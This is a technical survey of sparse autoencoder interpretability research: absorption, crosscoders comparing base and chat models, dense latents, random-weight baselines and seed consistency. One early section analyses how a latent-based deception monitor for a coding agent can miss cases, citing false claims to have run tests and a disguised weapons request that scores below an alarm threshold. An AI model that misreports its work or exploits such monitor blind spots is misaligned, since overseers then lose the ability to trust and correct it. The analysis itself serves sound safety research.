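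*C²R* (2026) penalises redundant activations directly. It criticises penalties on decoder overlap, such as the one in OrtSAE, because absorption appears in which latents the encoder activates. In the two-direction example, the merged decoder direction overlaps with *s* by 0.71, which is large enough to incur a substantial penalty. But in Gemma 2 2B, the overlap between the "short" latent (1085) and the S probe was only 0.12, or 0.014 when squared for a squared penalty.

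### What a silent latent means for a monitor

Suppose a company monitors a coding agent with a latent that seems to detect deception. In evaluations, it catches 95% of deceptive statements. The 5% it misses are all false claims to have run the tests, which have their own latent. These claims may be the most common kind of deception in a coding agent, so the monitor could miss nearly all the cases that matter. Lowering the alarm threshold can help with partial absorption, but not when the latent's activation is exactly zero.

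A latent's most strongly activating examples can't reveal this problem, because they only include inputs on which it is active. The monitor's developers need labelled examples of many kinds of deception, and they need to report the detection rate separately for each kind. A latent can also be inactive for geometric reasons, even when no other latent has taken over its role.

The signal is still recoverable after absorption. In the example with *s* and *w*, the S latent's encoder outputs zero on "short", but its decoder direction is still *s*, and the dot product of *s* with the activation is 1. A monitor could therefore read the activation along the decoder direction, though this would pick up more interference from other features. A probe trained on labelled examples avoids the SAE, and in the spelling experiments no SAE latent matched the probes' average F1.

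Reading the decoder direction doesn't fix hedging or an L0 that is too low, because these distort the decoder as well. Suppose a latent for weapon instructions has picked up a component of −0.3 from "children's story", since the two rarely occur together. A request for weapon instructions disguised as a children's story would then score about 0.7 instead of 1, and would not trigger an alarm with a threshold of 0.8.

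## Chat-only and always-active latents

The pressure towards sparsity that causes absorption can also make two models look more different than they are. When researchers compared a language model before and after chat training, thousands of latents seemed to exist only in the chat version. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that most of them failed a test of whether they were exclusive to that version. Researchers had also long suspected that latents active on a large share of tokens were training failures, but *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) traced them to the model's own activations. Both groups tested their latents against what they would expect to see if the latents were artefacts.

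### One dictionary for two models

A chat model starts as a *base model*, trained to continue text, which its developers then fine-tune on conversations. A *crosscoder* compares the two. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this method in 2024. It is an SAE whose encoder reads both models' activations on the same text and gives each latent *j* a single strength f_j. Each latent has two decoder directions, one for each model:

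ĥ_base = Σ f_j d_j^base + b^base

ĥ_chat = Σ f_j d_j^chat + b^chat

If a concept is useful only for rebuilding the chat model's activations, its base direction should shrink towards zero. Lindsey and colleagues therefore compared the lengths of the two directions, using a score that Minder and colleagues write as

Δ = ½ (1 + (‖d^chat‖ − ‖d^base‖) / max(‖d^chat‖, ‖d^base‖))

The score Δ is 0.5 when a latent's base and chat directions are equally long, and 1 when the base direction has zero length. Minder and colleagues call a latent "chat-only" if Δ is at least 0.9, which means its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction.

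They trained crosscoders with 73,728 latents on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The crosscoder trained with an L1 penalty had 3,176 chat-only latents by this score. But a short base direction shows only that the crosscoder doesn't use that latent to rebuild the base model's activations, so the base model could still represent the concept.

### Complete shrinkage

The crosscoder's L1 penalty charges for the length of both directions:

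μ Σ f_j (‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^chat‖)

Suppose a concept has the same direction in both models, with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. To keep the example simple, fix the latent's activation at 1, use the squared error and set μ to 0.6. A base direction of length *d* then costs

(0.3 − d)² + 0.6d

This is lowest at *d* = 0. The same calculation for the chat model gives a length of 0.7 instead of 1. The penalty shortens each length by 0.3, reducing the base model's to 0. Accurate lengths would have given Δ = 0.85, below the cut-off, but the crosscoder's lengths give Δ = 1.

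Minder and colleagues call this *complete shrinkage*, an extreme form of the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes in ordinary SAEs. The base model's share of the concept ends up in the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the crosscoder fails to rebuild.

### Latent decoupling

In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder reconstructs the concept in the base model, but with different latents. In the simplest case, one chat-only latent and one base-only latent point in the same direction. On a token where both models have the concept at strength 1, the penalties are as follows.

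| | One shared latent | Two separate latents |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty (before multiplying by μ) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Active latents | 1 | 2 |

The L1 penalty is the same for one shared latent as for two separate ones, so it doesn't favour the shared latent. Separate latents can even save space in the dictionary. If the two models use the concept on overlapping but different sets of tokens, giving each case its own latent takes three latents, for "both", "chat only" and "base only". Two latents give the same loss if one is active whenever the chat model uses the concept and the other whenever the base model does. The chat model's latent then looks exclusive to that model, although it often fires on tokens where the base model uses the concept too.

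Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of latents in their L1 crosscoder where the chat direction of one had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the base direction of the other. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were mainly active in different contexts. In those cases, chat training may have changed when the model uses an existing concept. That would be a real difference between the models, but the label "chat-only" would be misleading because the concept isn't new.

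### Latent scaling

If a latent is truly specific to the chat model, its chat direction should be of little use for rebuilding the base model's activations. If the latent is an artefact, the direction should work for both. *Latent scaling* tests this by finding the multiple β of the latent's contribution that best fits the base activations:

β_base = the β that minimises Σ ‖β f_j(x) d_j^chat − h_base(x)‖²

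The sum runs over a large sample of tokens. The same calculation with the chat activations gives β_chat, and the score is the ratio

ν = β_base / β_chat

A ratio ν near 0 suggests a chat-specific latent, and a ratio near 1 suggests that both models have the concept equally. Suppose a latent fires on 100 tokens and the chat model has the concept at strength 1 on all of them. If the base model has it at strength 1 on 70 of the tokens and not at all on the other 30, ν is 0.7. It is also 0.7 if the base model has the concept at strength 0.7 on all 100 tokens.

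Even a truly chat-specific latent can have a ratio above zero, because its direction overlaps with those of other features in the base model. Any cut-off is therefore a judgement, and Minder and colleagues counted a latent as falsely exclusive when ν exceeded 0.6.

To find the cause, they repeated the calculation separately on the base model's reconstruction and its reconstruction error. A latent affected by complete shrinkage should help to explain the error, while one affected by latent decoupling should help to explain the reconstruction. The L1 crosscoder had many latents of both kinds. They found similar patterns in an L1 crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained independently on the same two models.

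### How many latents failed

Minder and colleagues ran the test on five pairs of models. Three pairs consist of a base model and its chat version. The other two consist of an already fine-tuned model and a version trained further on medicine or reasoning. The table shows how many latents looked exclusive to the later model by the length score, and what share of these failed latent scaling.

| Models compared | L1: exclusive | L1: failed | BatchTopK: exclusive | BatchTopK: failed |
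|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat and medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none to test |
| Qwen 1.5B, two reasoning models | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none to test |

BatchTopK reduces both artefacts. It doesn't penalise the length of the decoder directions, so a weak base direction can remain. It also limits the number of active latents, which favours one shared latent over two twin latents.

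A crosscoder that finds no exclusive latents can't mislabel any, so the two zeros at the bottom of the table are less impressive than they look. BatchTopK is also biased towards shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, beats one that lowers it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. When they gave each model its own budget of active latents, they got more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and no more latents passed the test.

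The length score also misses many latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder. For Gemma's base and chat models, 301 latents had a ratio below 0.2, more than twice the 134 that the length score picked out. The L1 crosscoder had only 13 latents with ratios that low, despite its 3,176 candidates.

### Do the latents matter to the chat model?

A latent could be specific to the chat model and still have no effect on its answers. To test for an effect, Minder and colleagues added the chat contributions of a chosen set of latents to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. If the latents account for the difference between the models, the predictions should move closer to those of the real chat model. They measured this distance as KL divergence over 512 conversations.

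They compared the top and bottom halves of the 3,176 highest-scoring latents in each crosscoder. Near the start of the answers, where the two models differ most, the top half of the BatchTopK latents removed 50% of the divergence and the bottom half 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the higher length scores did no better than the other half. Ranking the same L1 latents by latent scaling instead produced a set that did nearly as well as the best BatchTopK latents, so the L1 crosscoder had learned useful latents that ranking by length score did not separate from the rest.

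Neither crosscoder captured the whole difference. Adding all the latents removed 78% of the divergence near the start of answers and 59% over full answers. Over full answers, the part of the chat activations that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference as the part they reconstructed.

### Latents that survived

Many of the surviving latents in Gemma's BatchTopK crosscoder have a clear role in conversation. One responds to requests for harmful instructions. Another responds to stereotypes, with an activation of 48 on a user's remark about disliking French people and zero on a question about building a bomb. Others respond to false statements by the user, requests for a summary, or a refusal the model has just given. One fires on questions the model lacks the information to answer, such as "What is the current Gold price?", but not on "What determines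 the current Gold price?"

Steering supports two of these labels. Minder and colleagues asked the chat model how to make cheese while adding the direction for harmful instructions. The model replied that it couldn't give instructions for making cheese at home and mentioned safety precautions. When they added the stereotype direction instead, at five times the strength, the model warned about harmful stereotypes. In both cases it still went on to talk about making cheese.

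About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's at only these markers reduced the divergence at least as much as adding the best half of the latents did. Much of what chat training changes therefore seems to pass through a few tokens that ordinary text doesn't contain.

Two papers change the crosscoder itself. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) observes that standard crosscoder training does nothing to make latents exclusive, and proposes a version for narrow fine-tuning, the setting in which BatchTopK found no exclusive latents. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves some latents for each model and fixes their directions in the other model at zero. This removes the pressure for those latents to become shared, but because the zero length is imposed,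 it is not evidence that the other model lacks the concept. A reserved latent could still duplicate something the other model represents, as in latent decoupling, so researchers would still need a test like latent scaling.

### Latents that are active on too many tokens

SAEs are supposed to have latents that are rarely active, but some fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. These *dense latents* are hard to interpret from examples because they fire on many kinds of text. Some SAE developers have added penalties to get rid of them.

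In the L1 crosscoder, the more often a chat-only latent was active, the more its direction tended to explain the crosscoder's reconstruction error on the base model. This gives some reason to distrust frequently active latents in that crosscoder, but it doesn't show that dense latents in ordinary SAEs are artefacts.

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents reflect something in the activations or are created by SAE training regardless of the data. They took an SAE for the last layer of Gemma 2 2B and found the subspace spanned by its dense latents, meaning all the directions that combinations of them can produce. They set the activations to zero within this subspace and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE should still have dense latents if training creates them, but not if they reflect the part of the activations that was removed. For comparison, they trained another SAE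 after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents.

With the dense subspace removed, the new SAE learned almost no dense latents, while the comparison SAE still learned many. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

This is good evidence that dense latents come from something in the activations, but weaker evidence that the model uses what they represent. The comparison matched the number of latents removed but not how much of the activations' variance they accounted for, so it can't separate signals the model needs from large variations that have little effect on its output.

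### Pairs that point in opposite directions

Most dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Sun and colleagues scored each pair of latents by multiplying the cosine between their encoder directions by the cosine between their decoder directions, then gave each latent its highest score with any other latent. Two exact opposites score (−1) × (−1) = 1. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9.

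*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) showed that the SAE's objective can cause this pairing. Latents can't be negative, so an SAE measures a variable upwards or downwards from a fixed starting point, the decoder bias. When reconstruction is near-perfect, the L1 penalty is the total distance of the variable's values from the bias, which is smallest when the bias is at their median.

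Suppose a variable takes the values 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2 on five tokens. The median is 0, and one latent can represent the two values above it with a sparsity penalty of 3. If the values are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the median is 2. The SAE then needs one latent for the values above 2 and another for the values below, with a total penalty of 6. A single latent measuring up from 0 would have a penalty of 10. In general, a variable gets one latent if it sits at its minimum on more than half the tokens, and two otherwise. Neither latent in a pair is active on more than half the tokens, which fits the 50% ceiling on the observed dense latents.

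A pair can therefore represent a real variable even though the split into two latents comes from the SAE. Dorrell's proof assumes an L1 penalty, so it doesn't cover the pairs that Sun and colleagues also found in TopK SAEs. Researchers should read such a pair as one variable that can be positive or negative, rather than look for a separate meaning in each half.

The directions of individual dense latents may not match the ones the model uses. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that dense latents span much the same subspace when the seed changes, but the individual latents differ. When several variables are present on nearly every token, sparsity does little to narrow down the possible directions.

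### What dense latents represent

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into several kinds. Some track position, such as the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or whole text. The sentence and paragraph latents are most common before layer 10. The paragraph latents did not respond to line breaks that the researchers inserted, which suggests that these latents track the actual structure of the text.

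In early layers, other dense latents separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from the remaining words. In the last layer, about a fifth of the dense latents raise or lower the scores of next tokens that begin with a particular letter. One of them is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. The latents in the absorption experiments instead concerned the first letter of the current token.

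The best-tested kind controls the *entropy* of the model's predictions, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. These latents read from directions that the output matrix maps to nearly zero, so they barely change any logit directly. But the model rescales the residual stream by its overall size before computing the logits, so a large component in one of these directions shrinks everything else and makes the predictions less certain. Sun and colleagues found that ablating one such pair lowered the entropy, as this explanation predicts, and that the effect was much smaller when they held the rescaling fixed. Other latents of this kind had almost no effect on entropy, so their role is still unclear.

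Some dense latents in the middle layers seem to change their meaning from one text to another. One pair in layer 12 distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one article, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Steering along such pairs often moved the model's continuation towards the topic that the latent had followed in that text. When a language model judged the continuations against examples from the same text, it found 2–5% unclear, compared with 53–80% when the examples came from other texts. Sun and colleagues suggest that these directions track the current topic, whatever it is, though they can't exclude a fixed but very abstract meaning. If the directions do track the current topic, a label based on a latent's top examples from many texts would miss its function.

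More than half of the dense latents remain unexplained, and Sun and colleagues suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. The approach they used for the whole group could also test these latents individually. A mixture of sparse features should be nearly constant on tokens where none of those features is present, but a true dense variable, such as position, should still vary on those tokens.

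## Interpretable features from random weights

A transformer with random weights has no learned features for an SAE to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the activations of such transformers, and the latents often scored about as well on the usual tests as latents from trained models. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained model but fixed parts of the SAE at random values. These SAEs came close to normal ones on several scores. Both results make a good score weaker evidence that a feature is real, though neither shows that the features found in trained models are false.

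### Five versions of each model

Heap and colleagues used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each.

| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | Learned | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights |
| Fully randomised | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained embeddings | Random, as above |
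| Before training | Random starting values | Random starting values |
| Noise control | A new random vector each time a token occurs | Learned |

In the noise control, a word has a different vector every time it appears, so no latent can learn to respond to that word. Descriptions of this control's latents should predict no better than guessing.

They trained TopK SAEs on each version, usually with 64 latents per dimension and 32 active at a time. Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 latents from each SAE. It then used each description to judge whether the latent was active on the tokens marked in a passage. The score is the probability that it ranks a correct marking above an incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

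In the largest model, the scores of the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The random versions did worse relative to the trained one in the smallest model, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. The trained and random versions were also much closer to each other in reconstruction accuracy than either was to the control. The pattern held when Heap and colleagues varied the number of latents and when they trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much text.

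The interpretability score also did not distinguish a poor SAE from better ones. One SAE trained on the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters had only two latents per dimension and only four active at a time. Its reconstructions were clearly worse than those of the larger SAEs, but its latents scored about as well.

The null models with re-randomised weights resembled the trained model more than the null model from before training did, particularly in how strongly the latents activated. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because training changes the overall size of the weights, and their randomisation preserved the trained size. A null model whose weights differ in size from the trained model's could therefore make an SAE's results look more dependent on learning than they are.

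### Latents for single tokens

The average scores hid a difference in what the latents responded to. For each latent, Heap and colleagues took its most strongly activating passages and calculated the share q_t of its total activation that fell on each distinct token *t*. They then computed the entropy

H = −Σ q_t log q_t

A latent that is active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of log 8 ≈ 2.1. In the trained models, average entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomised models, average entropy was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

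One latent from a fully randomised model fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Another fired on "Christian" in "Hans Christian Anderson" and "Christian leaders". These latents detect a string of letters regardless of what it means. The automatic descriptions don't always make this obvious. The description of the "Stark" latent, for example, was about people or entities with authority over something.

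A commenter in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, an online discussion of the result, pointed out that single-token latents easily score well. A description only has to name the token for a language model to predict the activations almost perfectly. The data for individual latents support this explanation. In the randomised models, latents active on a wider range of tokens tended to have lower scores. The trained model also had latents that were active on many different tokens and still scored well.

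Entropy can't replace the interpretability score, because the noise control had consistently high entropy even though its latents meant nothing. The combination of high entropy and a good description was characteristic of the trained model.

### Preserving structure or creating it

Why should a random network have anything for an SAE to describe? Heap and colleagues considered two hypotheses. The first is that text already has sparse structure, which random weights preserve. Suppose an input vector is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is a long list of mostly zero feature strengths and the columns of *D* are the feature directions. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives

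Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed from *D* to *WD*, but the sparse list *z* is the same, so an SAE may still recover it. In a language model, the most obvious sparse list is the vocabulary, because each position holds one token out of tens of thousands.

The other hypothesis is that random networks create sparse structure. To test it, Heap and colleagues generated data from 512 known features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and compared it with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. At the same reconstruction accuracy, SAEs needed much less activity to represent the structured data than the noise. The researchers then passed both datasets through a two-layer network with random weights. The network's outputs were fairly sparse for both, and the structured data was only slightly easier to represent sparsely than the noise.

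They found some support for both hypotheses and left open which matters more in transformers. Created structure could help explain the good reconstructions, but it can't explain good descriptions by itself. A good description predicts where a latent fires in a text, which is possible only if the latent depends consistently on the text. The noise control removed that consistency, and its interpretability scores fell to chance.

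### A test with 3,200 known features

Korznikov and colleagues first trained SAEs on artificial activations whose true features were known. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and made about 20 features active on each input. They gave the SAEs 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the data. For each true feature, they found the latent with the closest decoder direction.

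When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU (an SAE that learns a separate threshold for each latent) and Matryoshka recovered almost none, although they explained roughly 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

This test is hard because the readings are noisy. For random directions, the noise in each reading is estimated at √(k/d), which is about √(20/100) ≈ 0.45 here, compared with 0.16 for 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions. Around 40 absent features would therefore give a higher reading than a typical present one. TopK's result shows that an SAE could still find the directions. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's fixed limit on the number of active latents for each input allows fewer alternative solutions.

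They also tried giving the features uneven frequencies, which is more realistic. The most common features were present on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about three in a million. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%. They recovered almost only the most common features.

This looks worse when we count features than when we count their occurrences. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. An SAE that ignores the rest loses little reconstruction accuracy, but it would miss a rare feature, such as one that triggers an unusual behaviour.

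The ranking of the SAE types may not hold generally. Korznikov and colleagues also trained them on the artificial data from *SynthSAEBench*, where TopK again did best and Matryoshka came last. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who built that benchmark, found that Matryoshka recovered features best in their main comparison, which did not include TopK. The two groups used different training settings and different measures of recovery, so their results aren't directly comparable. Both, however, found SAEs that reconstructed well but had poor directions.

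### SAEs with frozen parts

We have no list of a language model's true features, so Korznikov and colleagues built baselines that should be bad at finding them. They had noticed that after 5% of the training steps, most of a JumpReLU SAE's decoder directions were still close to their random starting points, yet the SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end of training. This raised the possibility that SAEs score well mainly by making good use of random directions.

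They tested three baselines:

- The *frozen decoder* has random decoder directions that never change. Training adjusts only the encoder and biases.
- The *soft-frozen decoder* also starts with random directions, but they can move as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- The *frozen encoder* has random encoder directions that never change. Each latent learns only its activation threshold and its decoder direction.

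They trained these and ordinary SAEs on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, at an L0 of 160. The frozen decoder shown here started from random directions that matched the covariance of the model's activations.

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one latent | Sparse probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
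| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Causal editing tests whether replacing latent values can change one fact without changing others. An experimenter uses training to select some of the latents, then replaces their values for "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others.

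The paper's headline figures compare the trained SAE with the best baseline for each score. The baseline scored 0.87 against the SAE's 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on every score.

### How random the baselines were

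The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests, because a direction can turn by up to 37 degrees and still have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. A latent that starts in a random direction *r*, at right angles to a true feature *f*, can move to 0.8*r* + 0.6*f*. Its cosine similarity with the feature is then 0.6, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction in Gemma.

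Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ of lying within the allowed range of any starting direction. That rules out a nearly exact match, but a partial match can still affect a model's behaviour. In the absorption experiments, the latent for "short" had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S direction, and its component along that direction affected the model's spelling.

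In the paper's own tests with a tighter limit of 0.95, which lets each direction turn only 18 degrees, causal editing still scored 0.68. A decoder with the same kind of random start but no movement scored 0.56. The learned part of each direction therefore seems to contribute much of the soft-frozen decoder's success at editing.

For interpretability and sparse probing, the frozen encoder is the more relevant baseline, because both scores depend on when a latent is active. The encoder determines this, and the other two baselines train the encoder freely. The frozen encoder did worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7 for interpretability, where guessing gives 0.5. It is still surprising that some did so well, so a few impressive examples prove little about an SAE with tens of thousands of latents.

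The causal editing results outside layer 12 are hard to interpret. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail completely on the target fact and succeed completely on the others. One frozen SAE on Llama explained none of the variance and performed at chance in probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing. The trained SAEs on Llama and on layer 19 of Gemma scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so a baseline that comes close to those scores has matched SAEs that hardly worked as editing tools.

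Across the three layers, trained SAEs were significantly better than the frozen versions in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for single-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three seeds per comparison, the other 19 comparisons could easily include differences too small to detect.

In an audit of SAE benchmarks, Chanin repeated single-latent sparse probing on the same SAE with different seeds. The results varied enough that a gap below 0.035 between two single runs would be unreliable. The headline gap of 0.03 is about that size. A newer version of the test, with 113 datasets instead of five, can detect gaps of about 0.004. Repeating the frozen comparison with this version would show much more clearly how far ahead the trained SAEs are.

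On artificial data, Chanin found that SAEs with more accurate directions generally scored higher on sparse probing. But the test became too easy with 16 latents. Almost every trained SAE detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, even though the average similarity between an SAE's directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Korznikov and colleagues found that frozen TopK SAEs scored competitively with trained ones on Gemma, and they infer that TopK's success on artificial data doesn't carry over to language models. This doesn't follow from their results. If the scores can't establish that an SAE has found the true features, they aren't evidence that TopK missed them.

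The paper describes itself as a criticism of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". It recommends that developers of a new SAE train all three baselines on the same data, use several seeds where possible, and report the gap for each score separately. This advice is sensible, but testing the soft-frozen decoder with several movement limits would make the comparison more informative.

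### Tests that do separate trained from random models

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, its 2023 study of a one-layer model, Anthropic also trained an SAE on a version of the model with random weights. Many of the latents responded to single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". The others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers found no sensible interpretation for them. Interpretability scores also separated the trained model from the random one, which fits the larger gap that Heap and colleagues found in their smallest model.

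*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) uses models trained on records of chess and Othello games. The records list only the moves, so a model has to work out where the pieces are. Researchers therefore have a list of properties to look for, such as "there is a knight on f3".

They defined two scores. *Coverage* is the F1 score of the best latent for detecting each property, averaged over all properties. *Board reconstruction* measures how well latents recover the board in new games, using only those that are right at least 95% of the time when they signal a property.

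In the trained chess model, some latents detected a knight on f3, or a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board, and were right more than 95% of the time. Heap and colleagues cite the study's finding that SAEs were considerably better at extracting meaningful structure from trained chess models than from ones with random weights. A good detector of board positions, unlike a single-token latent, has to combine information from many earlier moves, which the trained models had learned to do.

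Heap and colleagues suggest a different reason why the board-game results contrast with their own. Rare things in language, such as an unusual word, tend to have a meaning of their own, whereas useful concepts in chess need not be rare. The board-game study changed both the data and the scoring method, so we can't tell which change explains the difference. Its scores also depend on which properties the researchers chose to list.

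A test can also examine a network's computation instead of its activations. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes SAEs trained to make the connections through an MLP layer sparse, so that each output latent depends on only a few input latents. The *Jacobian* is the matrix showing how much a small change in each input latent would change each output latent. It was substantially sparser in trained language models than in random ones, with no loss in the interpretability of the latents. Jacobian sparsity is therefore a better candidate for detecting learned structure than a description of when a latent fires.

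*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for using null models throughout interpretability research. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. The paper gives a similar example from a randomly initialised language model. The model's activations correlated with whether film reviews were positive or negative, and a simple probe trained on them did better than chance.

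Randomising the whole model is only one possible control. Randomising a single block tests whether the result depends on what that block learned, and a partly trained model can show when a feature appears. Shuffling the labels tests whether a probe would find a pattern in any labels. These tests don't have to take much compute. If the trained model scores better than all 20 randomised copies, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The paper still calls this "a low bar", because several incompatible explanations of the same model can all pass.

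### SAEs against simple probes

Another way to judge SAEs is whether they help with practical tasks. A simple probe has usually been better than an SAE at detecting a known concept. Chanin cites Kantamneni and colleagues, who found that probes built on SAE latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression on the activations. This held when training examples were scarce, when some labels were wrong and when the test data came from a different distribution. A Google DeepMind team reported a similar result on a safety-related detection task and gave SAE research a lower priority.

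The newest results show the same pattern for images. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), a linear classifier reached an F1 of about 0.998 on Imagenette, a small set of photographs. The best combinations of SAE latents reached 0.897 for a TopK SAE and 0.752 for a ReLU SAE. The comparison favoured the classifier because it learned from labels and was scored on its training examples.

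An SAE's features may be present in the model even if the SAE does worse than a probe. In *SynthSAEBench*, probes did better than the best SAE even though every true feature is a direction by construction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this weakness to how SAEs are designed and trained. Probes also need labelled examples of a concept chosen in advance, whereas an SAE can suggest concepts that nobody was looking for.

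Probes can also fail when features overlap. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tested linear probes and SAEs on new combinations of familiar concepts. In its simplest example, the training data contains concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but never 1 with 3. When there are more concepts than dimensions, a linear probe can fit the combinations it has seen and fail on the new one. SAEs failed too, even with full supervision. *Sparse coding*, which searches for the best sparse combination of directions for each input, recovered the concepts. An SAE replaces that search with a single pass through its encoder, which is much faster but can activate the wrong latents even when suitable directions exist.

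## Different features from repeated training runs

If a latent reflects something in the model, we would expect a second SAE trained on the same activations to find it too. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this with SAEs that differed only in their random seed. For Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents each shared only about 30% of them. Later studies found that the latents that don't recur usually matter less, and that the percentage depends a great deal on how it is calculated.

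### Matching latents between runs

The latents of an SAE have no natural order, so latent 500 in one run has no connection with latent 500 in another. Paulo and Belrose calculated the cosine similarity between every latent in one SAE and every latent in the other. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. A latent counts as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. Latents that fail this test are *orphans*.

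Chance matches are not a concern at this threshold, because the closest of 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. The similarities formed a high cluster and a low cluster, so a cut-off between them is reasonable.

Across nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents had good descriptions. One, whose description scored 0.865, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The closest latent in another run responded to characters embedded in longer words. Overlap between seeds fell when the SAEs had more latents or more of them active at once, and rose with longer training.

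One-to-one pairing can also leave latents without a partner. Suppose one run has a single latent where another run has four, all with the same decoder direction but each active on a different quarter of the cases. The pairing matches one of the four and leaves out the other three. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) instead uses *optimal transport*, which weights each latent by its average squared activation and can divide that weight among several partners. Here it would assign a quarter of the single latent's weight to each of the four. In a full SAE, each latent's shares also depend on how the other latents are matched, so they are harder to interpret.

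In practice this doesn't explain the low overlap, because Paulo and Belrose got nearly the same percentage when they let several latents share a partner. A more basic problem is that comparing decoder directions ignores when the latents are active. Suvorikova and colleagues proved that even if two SAEs both reconstruct the activations perfectly, a latent from one and a latent from the other can have identical decoder directions and never be active together, or perpendicular ones and always be active together.

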